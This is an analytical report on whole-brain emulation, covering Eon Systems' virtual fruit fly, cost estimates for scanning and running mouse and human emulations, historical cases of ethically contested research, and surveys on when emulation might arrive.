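Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, gave the most famous demonstration of 2026. Its chief executive announced the upload on 8 March in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), and the claim alarmed many fly neuroscientists. The company's video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating.

Two days later, in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), the company described how it works. The fly goes through the same loop every 15 milliseconds:

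1. Something happens in the virtual world. If a leg touches sugar, the program activates the fly's taste neurons, and if dust lands on an antenna, it activates touch neurons.
2. A model of about 140,000 neurons, based on the FlyWire map, works out which neurons fire next. Each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold.
3. The program reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Some of them mean "walk forward", "turn" or "groom".
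4. Separate control programs turn these commands into leg movements in a simulated body with 87 joints. The movements change what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon's contribution was to connect the brain model, vision model and body, which other researchers had already published. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each command should affect the body. They call the fly's vision somewhat "decorative", because it hardly changes what the fly does. The model also has no hormones or changing moods, and no rules for strengthening or weakening connections, so the fly can't form long-term memories.

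The control programs produce most of the behavior a viewer notices. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that these programs can already make the body walk, and that the demonstration leaves out the roughly 15,000 nerve-cord neurons that coordinate a real fly's legs. You could replace the brain with three rules (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk) and the video would look much the same. The missing nerve cord may matter even more than this suggests. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior* covers an analysis in which the sensory neurons in each part of the body had the most influence over the muscles and glands in the same part. If that is right, a brain without the body's local circuits lacks the immediate cause of most of a fly's behavior.

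Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, made a similar point with an experiment. Her team connected a model of a worm's nervous system to the fly body and trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes other neuroscientists who suspect that random wiring would work too. Brunton's result means that lifelike walking is very weak evidence of a successful emulation. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model is useless, because her design is different from Eon's. The 2024 model behind Eon's also did predict which real neurons take part in feeding. A better test would be to scramble the connectome and see whether the fly still behaves normally.

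Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without saying how it was measured. Futurism gives a figure of 95 percent for the earlier brain model alone, so Andregg's figure may describe that model's predictions rather than the fly in the video. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 research and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepts that the fly isn't a full copy and prefers to call it an embodied model.

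Eon is small. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, reports a first funding round of $3.5 million. The same page wrongly describes a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain as a complete mouse brain map. Eon's chief scientist, Aurelia Song, also leads the brain-preservation company Nectome. Eon lists Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, two of the best-known writers on the consequences of emulation, among its advisers.

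Eon is less open than the institutes whose data it uses. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it published the code for the brain model, which was already mostly public, but hadn't released the link between brain and body. Its schedule for emulating a mouse has also slipped. A job notice from September 2025, Eon Systems' *Expansion Microscopy Scientist*, promised a fully emulated mouse within two years, and in March 2026 the estimate was still two years.

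### What a mouse would cost

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to proofread the tracing. The newer estimate of $100 million, from Schons's essay for Asimov Press, relies on expansion microscopy, E11's barcodes and PATHFINDER, a Google program that traces and proofreads neurons. Nearly all of the saving has to come from proofreading.

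According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. At $100 each, a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion to map. Mapping them all for $100 million would mean spending about $1.40 per neuron, one-seventieth of the cost for the fish. Costs have already fallen by a factor of 165, so a further 70-fold drop isn't absurd. But the earlier drop took decades, and a mouse's neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fish larva's.

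The $100 million is a target that no one has reached yet. If someone does, a rich philanthropist or a well-funded start-up could afford to map a mouse brain. At the same $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would still cost about $120 billion.

### What it would cost to scan a person

A memo posted online in 2026 gives a much lower figure for a human scan because it assumes that software will do nearly all of the tracing. Its author wrote it with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, and says the model wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. Some of the numbers come from published experiments, though, so we can look up their sources.

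The memo concludes that 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. It starts from LICONN, an expansion-microscopy method whose developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain in 6.5 hours. One microscope working day and night at that speed would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would need

$$\frac{1{,}200{,}000}{1.3} \approx 900{,}000 \text{ microscope-years}$$

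Another kind of microscope, ExA-SPIM, collects images 56 times as fast, which would bring the total down to about 16,000. But its images don't yet show enough detail to trace every connection. The estimate therefore depends on a microscope nobody has built, one as sharp as the first and as fast as the second.

If somebody does, and it costs as much as ExA-SPIM does now, the microscopes would cost about $3–4 billion. Processing the tissue, which would arrive in 1.2 million blocks, would also take 1,000 to 2,000 people, according to the memo. Labelling more kinds of molecules could mean staining and imaging every block three or four times, which would raise the cost of imaging proportionally. A developer willing to wait four years could use a quarter as many microscopes.

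Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would be far more expensive. The memo estimates that it would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Wellcome's plan for a mouse brain implies a similar figure. It calls for 20 microscopes running for about five years, or 100 microscope-years, and a human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 240,000 microscope-years.

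Proofreading could still push the cost far above these estimates. Experts who corrected the cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron. At that rate, proofreading a whole human brain would take 150 million people one year. A human scan will be affordable only if software improves enough to replace almost all of them.

### What it would cost to run one

The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips per emulation comes from the same memo. Zanichelli and colleagues give the underlying requirements on their website: 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about $10^{19}$ calculations a second. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the model takes

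$$\frac{1 \text{ to } 3 \text{ petabytes}}{80 \text{ gigabytes}} \approx 12{,}500 \text{ to } 37{,}500 \text{ chips}$$

This is close to the memo's range. The calculations are a bigger problem. Brain models can't use the parts of the chip that make AI fast, and without them an H100 performs about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ calculations a second. At that rate, emulating a human brain would take about 150,000 chips.

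The memo proposes avoiding this by updating a connection only when a signal arrives. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, while a simple simulation updates every connection 10,000 times a second, so nearly all of that work is wasted. Skipping it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, according to a guess in the memo. Nobody has tested this on thousands of linked chips, where passing signals between them could cancel much of the speedup. The website's requirements also leave out long-term learning, which roughly doubles the memory needed for each connection. The lowest estimate, 10,000 chips, assumes that a developer can offset this extra memory by deleting most of the weakest connections without changing how the person thinks.

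I would therefore treat 10,000 as optimistic and 40,000 as plausible, with several hundred thousand possible if the shortcut fails.

 

At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

### Who could pay

The functional model needs its own budget. One way to find the rules by which neurons change is to grow them in dishes, stimulate them, and measure what happened inside. The memo puts a million such measurements at about $100 million and a hundred million at $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many a developer would need. Together the main costs look like this:

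| Part of the work | Rough cost | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Microscopes for a one-year scan | $3–4 billion | Nobody has built a suitable microscope |
| Experiments for the functional model | $100 million to $10 billion | The number of measurements is unknown |
| Hardware to store the scan | $100–500 million | Assumes the images compress a hundredfold |
| Running one emulation for a year | $175–700 million | Assumes the simulation shortcut works |

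The total is about $3 billion to $15 billion, excluding staff, practice runs on animals and failures. That is hundreds or thousands of times Eon's first funding round. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre and an unprecedented financial commitment.

Companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, and a human brain emulation would cost a small fraction of that. The American and Chinese governments could afford one, as could the largest technology companies and a few of the richest people alive. A consortium of universities would need funding from a government or a very large donor.

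Those who could afford an emulation might still have little reason to buy one, because human workers would cost much less. A senior professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour and thinks five times as fast as a person costs $8,000 for the equivalent of one hour of human work. If computing prices halved every two years, emulations would take more than a decade to become competitive with human workers, and AI may be cheaper than both.

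So the first buyer would probably want something other than labour. A government might want prestige or a military advantage, and a company might be betting that chips will get cheaper. A billionaire might want to go on living, which is close to what Andregg offers when he describes an upload as "free from illness and death". These buyers would have different reasons to care about ethical norms. Someone who expects to live on as an emulation has a strong interest in how the computer's owner treats that emulation, but might not care how the owner treats others.

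### Whether a small group could do it in secret

A small group can already work on fly brain emulation in secret, because maps of the fly brain are free and a single graphics chip can run a simple model of an insect's whole nervous system.

Eon might also be able to image a mouse brain, which would take about seven microscope-years with the hypothetical fast microscope. If each microscope cost what ExA-SPIM does now, Eon's $3.5 million would buy between 14 and 20 of them. Twenty could image a mouse brain in four months, but they would need 800 years to image a human brain.

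Anyone who wanted to scan a person in a year would have to buy thousands of microscopes. Manufacturers worldwide make only a few hundred research machines of these kinds a year, so suppliers would notice. The project would also have to recruit from a field of fewer than 500 people, most of whom know each other's work, though AI could take over some of the jobs. A large state could hide the project in a military programme, but a company would find it difficult to hide, and a small group almost certainly couldn't.

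The computing would be much easier to hide than the scanning. Twenty thousand chips provide only about 0.05 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a large cloud company could run an emulation on a small part of its existing data centres.

A small group could also steal a scan instead of making one. The raw images would fill about a zettabyte, too much to carry away, but the finished wiring diagram would take only a few petabytes and fit on about a hundred large hard drives. The thieves would still need a functional model and $40,000 an hour to run the emulation. Most criminals couldn't manage that, but a rival company could, as could a government that wanted to avoid paying for its own microscopes.

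### Whether the leaders are the least constrained

Janelia, Princeton, the Allen Institute and Google lead because they had expensive microscopes, good software and the patience to spend ten years working on a fly's brain. They do not seem to have got ahead by being unscrupulous, since they have reputations to protect and publish most of what they find.

This is only weak evidence against the claim that the least constrained developer will succeed first. Hardly any ethical rules apply to research on flies, so a ruthless rival would have gained nothing by ignoring them. The claim is about work that involves conscious mammals, human donors and human emulations, and nobody has got far enough with any of these for ruthlessness to be an advantage.

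Eon Systems plans to record from living mice eventually, according to its August 2025 job notice, *Neuroscience Functional Recording Lead*. Using private money, it could avoid the ethics review that its federally funded academic rivals face for the same work, so moving from flies to mice could leave it less constrained than they are.

Yet Andregg accepts a duty that no law imposes. He says that nobody knows what the virtual fly experiences, that the company wants to give it a rich environment, and that people who build this technology "have to care about the beings" they create. Mineault is much less worried and says flatly that virtual fly brains aren't conscious. Andregg's promise is welcome but easy to keep, since improving a virtual fly's environment costs almost nothing. We will learn more about his commitment when treating an emulated mouse well would delay an experiment that investors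 are waiting for.

Eon has been less careful about its public claims than about how it treats its fly. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns of "science by press release" and asks the field to agree on what would count as success. Preserving Hope explains that start-ups have an incentive to exaggerate because they need investors, investors follow excitement, and a headline about an upload reaches millions of people while a careful blog post reaches a few hundred. Exaggeration doesn't break the ethical norms against harming donors, animals or emulations. But if it brings in money, a developer that treats its subjects well could still gain a lead through unscrupulous publicity.

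Assisted dying laws already tightly constrain Nectome, though its method would be useful to any developer that later wants a well-preserved brain. The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues is the best account of these developers' capabilities. They deliberately left out ethics, which makes sense for a technical document, so the survey doesn't cover what the developers would refuse to do.

### Why leaders in flies may not lead in humans

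There are good reasons to doubt the claim by Alex Wissner-Gross, Eon's co-founder, that going from a fly to a mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another, and that their wiring drives much of what flies do. Learning matters far more in a mammal's cortex. One good fly map can therefore serve every laboratory, but emulating a person requires a map of that person's own brain. A developer of human emulations would need something like an industrial process for scanning brains repeatedly and reliably.

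A useful human emulation would also need to learn. An emulated fly could walk to food without forming memories, but an emulated engineer who couldn't form them would be useless within minutes. Nobody has good measurements of how connections change over hours and days in a living brain. The team that works this out might come from drug research or AI rather than from connectomics.

Scale alone could change who leads. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, so correcting the tracing by hand at FlyWire's pace would take 20 million person-years. That is too much work for skilled proofreaders, who were a great advantage with the fly, so the advantage would go to whoever has the best software and the most microscopes.

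Late entrants could also build on the current leaders' work, since fly maps, tracing methods and brain models are mostly public. A government or technology company could wait until a mouse emulation works, hire the people who built it, and spend a hundred times as much as they did. That newcomer might be subject to quite different ethical rules, so the good conduct of today's laboratories is little evidence of how the eventual leader would behave.

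A developer that leads in tools should keep its lead longer than one that leads in work on a single animal. Google's tracing software has worked on flies and is useful for fish, mice and people. Google also has the chips and the money, and it is the only current developer that already has several of the things a human emulation would need. But it relied on Janelia's biologists for the fly, and its work on connectomes doesn't show that it wants to emulate a person.

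## Historical cases: did the least constrained lead in other contested research?

Emulation laboratories have barely started on the work that ethical rules restrict, so the best evidence on whether a lack of scruples helps comes from other sciences. Limits differed between countries or laboratories in five fields: recombinant DNA, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), human embryonic stem cells, gene-edited babies, and monkey research. For each, we can ask who was first, who led five to ten years later, whether the work moved to more permissive places, and what happened to people who broke the rules.

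### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, biologists at Californian universities, joined DNA from different sources, making what is called recombinant DNA, and got bacteria to copy it. Some colleagues feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked everyone to suspend the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on rules for restarting them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

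The guidelines were safety norms that protected the public, so the case is only indirect evidence about ethical norms. But the guidelines did slow people down, and they slowed some methods much more than others.

Genentech, a new company that Boyer had co-founded, won the race to make human insulin in bacteria partly by choosing a method that the containment rules hardly affected, so it had no need to break them. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert wanted to copy the insulin gene from human tissue, which required the strictest containment. In 1978 the team flew to a secure laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, where contamination ruined the experiment. Genentech and the City of Hope hospital built the gene from chemicals instead, under the much lighter rules for synthetic DNA, and their bacteria made human insulin that summer.

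American universities and companies still led recombinant DNA research in the early 1980s. By then the NIH had relaxed its guidelines, because the accidents people feared hadn't happened. Little research moved to countries with laxer rules, and Gilbert's team had gone abroad for better containment.

Breaking the rules had mixed results. At the University of California, San Francisco, a team working on rat insulin used a carrier for the gene before the NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved carrier, and still published in 1977. They had to explain themselves to the Senate, but their careers survived. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave genetically altered cells to two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. Neither patient benefited, and Cline lost his post as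 head of department and several grants. American researchers began the first approved gene therapy in 1990.

### In vitro fertilisation

The British pioneers of IVF, Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy, were less cautious than their country's main medical funder wanted. The Medical Research Council turned down their funding application in 1971, partly because it wanted evidence from monkeys that the babies would be healthy. They carried on legally with private money, and Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in July 1978.

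The American doctor Landrum Shettles had been at least as bold as Edwards. In 1973 he mixed a couple's eggs and sperm at a New York hospital without its permission. His superior found out and stopped the experiment, Shettles left his job, and in 1978 a jury awarded the woman $50,000 for her distress. Unlike Shettles, Edwards had a hospital that let him work and years of published research on how human eggs mature.

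The British team gained little lasting advantage from being first. The National Health Service didn't give them a clinic, so they had to open a private one in 1980. A team at Monash University in Melbourne got better results by using fertility drugs to obtain several eggs at once, and in 1984 it announced the first birth from a frozen embryo. That same year the team's home state of Victoria, which had perhaps the strongest IVF programme, passed one of the world's first laws to regulate IVF.

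The United States restricted federal funding for IVF research but left private clinics free to offer treatment. From 1975 the government could fund the research only if a national ethics board approved it. The board lapsed in 1980, and there was no federal funding for more than a decade. A private clinic in Norfolk, Virginia, produced the first American IVF baby in December 1981, three years after Britain's first. Patients' fees then paid for a large industry.

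When IVF rules differ between countries, patients often travel even if laboratories don't move. Germany has long forbidden egg donation, so German couples go to Spain or the Czech Republic for it.

### Human embryonic stem cells

Stem cells from a human embryo can turn into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them normally destroys the embryo. James Thomson's team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. American scientists could still create new lines with other money, but federal funds paid for 63 percent of the country's academic research. Stem cell research is the best-measured of the five cases, because several teams have compared how much different countries published.

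Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, found that American output clearly lagged behind foreign output by 2004 and warned that the gap would probably grow if the trend continued.

*Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research* (Levine, 2008) compared papers that cited Thomson's discovery with papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Research on RNA interference also took off in 1998 but was uncontroversial. Through 2006, Americans produced 47 percent of the papers on RNA interference but only 36 percent of those related to embryonic stem cells. Israel's share of the stem cell papers was 6.5 times its usual share of biomedical research, and Singapore's was 8.8 times its usual share. Both countries permitted and funded the work.

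However, the gap didn't last. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) made the same comparison year by year. Relative to foreign output, American output was about 59 percent lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower between 2004 and 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Elite universities accounted for much of the recovery. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004, attracted about $50 million from donors within two years, and kept the work physically separate from anything the government funded. Less prestigious institutions recovered only partly. American scientists who worked with foreign partners were largely unaffected after 2001. The limits therefore most affected laboratories without rich donors or foreign partners.

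Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, extended the comparison to 2010. These are the shares of publications they found:

| Countries | Embryonic stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 34% |
| 34 countries with flexible rules | 54% | 37% |
| 10 countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 25% |

The first row probably overstates the American share a little. Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country with an author on it, so a study done mostly in Singapore with one American partner would count as American too. Levine credited only the corresponding author's country. American scientists also lost some ground in creating new cell lines, the activity the policy targeted. Even so, Britain came second with only 8 percent of the papers, so no permissive country came close to overtaking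 the United States.

The other two rows are better evidence that ethical limits can weaken a country's position. The restrictive group included Germany, Japan, France and Italy, which all have strong biologists and plenty of money. Their rules weren't the only reason they lagged, though. Levine found that Japan and France also lagged in RNA interference, which suggests they were slow to take up new biomedical techniques in general. He also thought long political arguments and uncertainty about future rules held scientists back, even in countries whose rules eventually became permissive.

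Much of the movement was inside the United States. Vakili and colleagues report that states provided $250 million for the field in 2007, and that publications rose in states that funded it early and fell in states that never did. California produced 30 percent of American papers in the field. Scientists who could find partners abroad didn't have to emigrate, and they chose those partners with the rules in mind. In this field they worked with people in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with people in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other fields.

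The most important advance of the period came from one of the restrictive countries. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and a year later it did the same with human cells. Yamanaka had wanted a method that didn't destroy embryos. Many laboratories adopted his method, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2012. Developers that refuse to use one method have a reason to look for another, and sometimes they find a better one.

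### Hwang Woo-suk's fraud

In 2004 South Korea seemed to have overtaken every other country in stem cell research. Hwang Woo-suk, a veterinarian at Seoul National University, announced that he had cloned a human embryo and taken stem cells from it. A year later he reported 11 more cell lines, made from the DNA of sick and disabled patients.

None of these lines existed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korean Created No Human Stem Cells*, the university's investigators found that Hwang had fabricated evidence in all his published papers on human cloning, although his cloned dog appeared to be genuine. Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication* quotes their findings about the eggs. Hwang's team had circulated a donation form among its female technicians and collected their signatures, a request that junior employees can't easily refuse. Hwang had also personally gone with a student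 to the hospital where she donated her eggs.

These methods helped Hwang obtain more than 2,000 human eggs, but he still failed. A team in Oregon led by Shoukhrat Mitalipov succeeded in 2013 with far fewer, after refining the technique on monkeys. Hwang didn't know how to do it, and ignoring the rules on egg donation couldn't fix that. The Oregon team's skill depended partly on animal experiments that raise their own objections.

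Hwang's punishment ended his work on human cells but not his career. AP's *Disgraced SKorean scientist’s conviction upheld* reports that South Korea's highest court upheld an 18-month suspended sentence for embezzling research funds and illegally buying eggs. Yoon's *Top court backs sacking of stem cell scientist Hwang* reports that Hwang also lost his stem cell licence and his university post. But he went on cloning animals at a private foundation. Akst's *Hwang Convictions Upheld* adds that the American patent office granted a patent on the cell line at the centre of the fraud.

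### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of the first babies from gene-edited embryos. He hoped to make them immune to HIV. Nobody could say whether the edits were safe, and the babies may pass them on to their own children. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) reports that his team had forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Three babies were born. A court convicted He and two of his colleagues, sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

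He Jiankui was certainly the first to produce gene-edited babies, but he didn't lead for long. Eight years later, nobody else is known to have produced any, so nobody leads in births, but respectable universities are ahead in technique. Moran (2026), in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*, reports that scientists in New York have changed human embryos precisely without the chromosome damage that He's type of editing can cause, and they didn't need a pregnancy to do it.

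Prison doesn't seem to have kept investors away from He Jiankui, either. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* reports that since his release he has claimed to have several million dollars in American funding. The centre campaigns against heritable gene editing.

Several American companies now want to do legally what He did illegally. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised almost $30 million from investors including OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Origin Genomics, in New York, tests its editing tools on stem cells from donated embryos. American law forbids using edited embryos to make babies, and NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Origin hopes to persuade Congress to change the law.

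Others are looking abroad. In KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies*, a Wall Street Journal reporter said that Preventive was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing was legal. She also said executives had privately claimed to have found an interested couple. Preventive's founder called that inaccurate and said there would be no baby until research had shown that the method was safe. Bootstrap Bio's founder expects early customers to travel to countries with loose IVF rules. This is good evidence that companies think about moving, but none has yet been reported to have produced a pregnancy abroad.

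Controversy has also made the work harder to fund. *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a Financial Times report, says that Bootstrap Bio closed because it couldn't raise more money. A rival, Manhattan Genomics, broke up after its founders quarrelled. Neither company had published a breakthrough. One venture investor told the Financial Times that ethical problems made his fund unwilling to back embryo editing for now. A developer with few scruples may therefore be unable to fund the extra experiments it is free to run.

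A less famous case suggests that He's downfall wasn't typical. In 2025 a young girl died in a gene-editing trial at a leading Shanghai hospital. Her treatment wouldn't have affected any future children, and the condition it was meant to correct didn't threaten her life. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the hospital's ethics board blamed the treatment for her death. Yet the penalties were minor, the hospital didn't disclose the outcome, and related research appeared in Nature. Journalists exposed the trial in July 2026. By November the scientist had lost his job, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. If journalists hadn't exposed the trial, the scientist would probably have kept his job and his lead.

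### Monkey research and cloning

China's work on monkeys best supports the claim. American researchers had cloned monkeys from embryonic cells in the 1990s, but nobody had managed to do it from the cells of a more developed animal. In January 2018 the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai announced that it had. Its scientists put 260 cloned embryos into 63 surrogate mothers. Four monkeys were born alive, and two soon died. A European ethics committee might well have refused to approve so many pregnancies for so few healthy animals.

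A year later the institute announced five clones of a macaque that lacked a gene for its body clock. The scientists had picked the original because its symptoms, which included poor sleep and signs of anxiety and depression, were especially severe. They argued that experiments on identical monkeys would need fewer animals. Shulman expects emulation developers to do something similar by altering many minds, keeping the most useful one, and copying it.

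Scientists in Shanghai have kept their lead. In 2024 they reported the first cloned rhesus monkey to survive into adulthood, and no American or European laboratory is known to have matched that result.

Some research has also moved from Europe to China. Nikos Logothetis, a prominent neuroscientist in Tübingen, gave up experiments on monkeys in Germany after an animal rights group secretly filmed his laboratory in 2014 and he received threats. Prosecutors accused him of mistreating animals, but a court dropped the case. His experiments were legal, but the hostility drove him to leave. In 2020 he announced that he and much of his group would move to a new primate research centre in Shanghai.

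Looser limits only partly explain China's lead in cloning monkeys and its strength in editing their genes. China also had generous state funding and large farms that bred monkeys cheaply. American laboratories used to buy many of their monkeys from China, and they struggled to find enough after it stopped exporting them in 2020. But China doesn't clearly lead in all brain research on monkeys, because the United States still allows invasive research on them and does a great deal of it.

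### Being first and staying ahead

The developer that came first had often lost its lead within a decade, or had never been the least constrained to begin with.

| Field | First | Ahead five to ten years later | Was the later leader the least constrained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Californian universities, 1973 | American universities and companies | No, they mostly followed the guidelines |
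| IVF | A British team, 1978 | Probably an Australian team | No clear sign of it |
| Embryonic stem cells | University of Wisconsin, 1998 | The United States | No, several countries were more permissive |
| Gene-edited babies | He Jiankui, 2018 | Nobody in births, universities in technique | No |
| Monkey cloning | Shanghai, 2018 | Shanghai | Probably, compared with Europe |

The people who fared worst had broken the rules where they worked. Shettles, Hwang and He lost their jobs, while Cline lost his position as head of department and several grants. All four depended on hospitals, licences or grants that others could take away. Scientists in Israel, Singapore and Shanghai did much better because they could do controversial work openly, with public money and good colleagues. If an unconstrained developer does come to lead in emulation, it will more likely resemble the Shanghai institute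 than He Jiankui, with its government's permission and no need to forge anything.

Knowledge and money seem to have mattered more than boldness. Edwards succeeded where Shettles didn't, and Mitalipov succeeded where Hwang didn't, because they had done more of the science. The United States recovered in stem cell research because its best universities could find other funds. This makes the least constrained developer less likely to build the first human emulation, since the main obstacles there are also gaps in neuroscience and enormous costs.

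We can't tell from five cases how often this happens. They are well known partly because of their scandals, and a laboratory that broke the rules undetected and prospered wouldn't appear in any list. Publication shares show who led in stem cells, but in the other fields the answer is a judgement that depends on what one counts. The countries differed in wealth, talent and luck as well as in their rules. The cases are mostly about reaching a result, so they are weak evidence about who would improve a working emulation fastest.

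### How emulation differs

Breaking the rules could bring rewards much sooner in emulation than in gene editing. Each gene-edited baby requires a new embryo and a pregnancy, and the parents won't know for decades how well the editing worked. A developer with one good emulation could copy it the same day and sell the work of every copy. Thirteen months passed between He Jiankui's announcement and his sentencing. A developer that doubled in size every 12 weeks, as in the earlier growth example, would grow about 25-fold in that time if nobody stopped it sooner. The first emulations wouldn't bring such quick rewards if they cost $40,000 an hour to run, because their owner would lose money on each copy.

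Customers wouldn't have to travel, either, so a permissive country could serve the whole world's market. A German couple who want a donated egg have to visit a clinic in another country, but a German company could buy engineering designs over the internet from emulations in any country that allowed them, perhaps without knowing that emulations had done the work.

Mistreatment would also be easier to hide once a scan exists. He Jiankui needed couples, doctors and a hospital, and Hwang needed women to donate eggs. Any of these people could have talked, and a former member of Hwang's laboratory did alert journalists. A developer with a finished scan and a functional model would need only computers and a small staff, and could eventually replace some of the staff with emulations. Those emulations would know what was happening, but their owner would control whom they could speak to.

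Before that point, emulation is much harder to hide than embryo editing. He Jiankui worked with a small team and equipment that many fertility clinics already have, whereas scanning a human brain quickly would take thousands of microscopes. Outsiders would have their best chance of noticing an unscrupulous project while it was still buying the microscopes, before it had an emulation to mistreat.

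## Surveys and forecasts: when emulation would come and whether AI comes first

The scientists in these historical cases had roughly the same tools as their rivals, but some emulation developers could have AI that does most of the neuroscience for them while others do not. That depends on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, arrives before emulation. The evidence on timing is mostly surveys and individual forecasts.

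### When neuroscientists expect emulation

*What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, taken between August and October 2024. Thirty-three specialised in how brains store memories, and the rest had work listed at a computational neuroscience conference. The survey defined an emulation strictly, as a digital brain whose responses nobody could tell apart from the original's.

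One question was about an animal whose brain researchers had preserved and mapped in detail, but whose brain activity they had never recorded while it was alive. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that an emulation could, in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 percent if the researchers also had detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells.

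If recordings improve the odds that much, a developer with no ethics committee to stop it from implanting electrodes in donors has an advantage. But respondents also had to assume in the second question, and not in the first, that the map captured every detail that matters for memory, so some of the 22 points may come from the better map.

The medians also don't show how divided the respondents were. When asked how likely it was that anyone could decode at least some memories from a well-preserved brain, many answered around 10 percent and many others around 75 percent. The memory specialists were more doubtful than the other respondents, although the difference could be due to chance.

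The survey then asked when someone would have emulated at least one worm, mouse and human. These are the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates for human emulation are less precise than they look because respondents had to pick the nearest year from a fixed list. The list jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. Only 7 percent of the conference group and 12 percent of the specialists replied, and 230 people finished the questionnaire. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it shouldn't have attracted emulation enthusiasts in particular. Respondents gave only a year, and some may have allowed for much better AI while others didn't.

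### What doctors and possible donors think

In October 2025 the same three researchers surveyed 334 American doctors for *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that a brain preserved intact down to its synapses would hold enough information to revive the patient one day. The question didn't mention emulation, so we can't compare this figure directly with the neuroscientists' 40 percent.

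The doctors' views on the law are more relevant to who would lead. In the survey, they considered a terminally ill patient who had chosen an assisted death, taken the drugs and lost consciousness. About 44 percent said it should be legal to start preservation before the patient's heart stops, and 29 percent said it shouldn't. Starting then would remove the delay that Nectome has spent years trying to work around. If lawmakers allowed this, a developer that obeyed the law could get brains as well preserved as those of a developer that ignored it. One of the researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in preservation, but the doctors came from a general medical survey platform.

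People who work in preservation are more hopeful about emulation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues surveyed 22 of them for *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025). On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation could ever revive anyone preserved by 2025. Fourteen expected emulation to become available before the other methods they considered, which involve repairing or rebuilding the body with tiny machines. The group is small and has a professional stake in the answer, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that it is likely to be optimistic.

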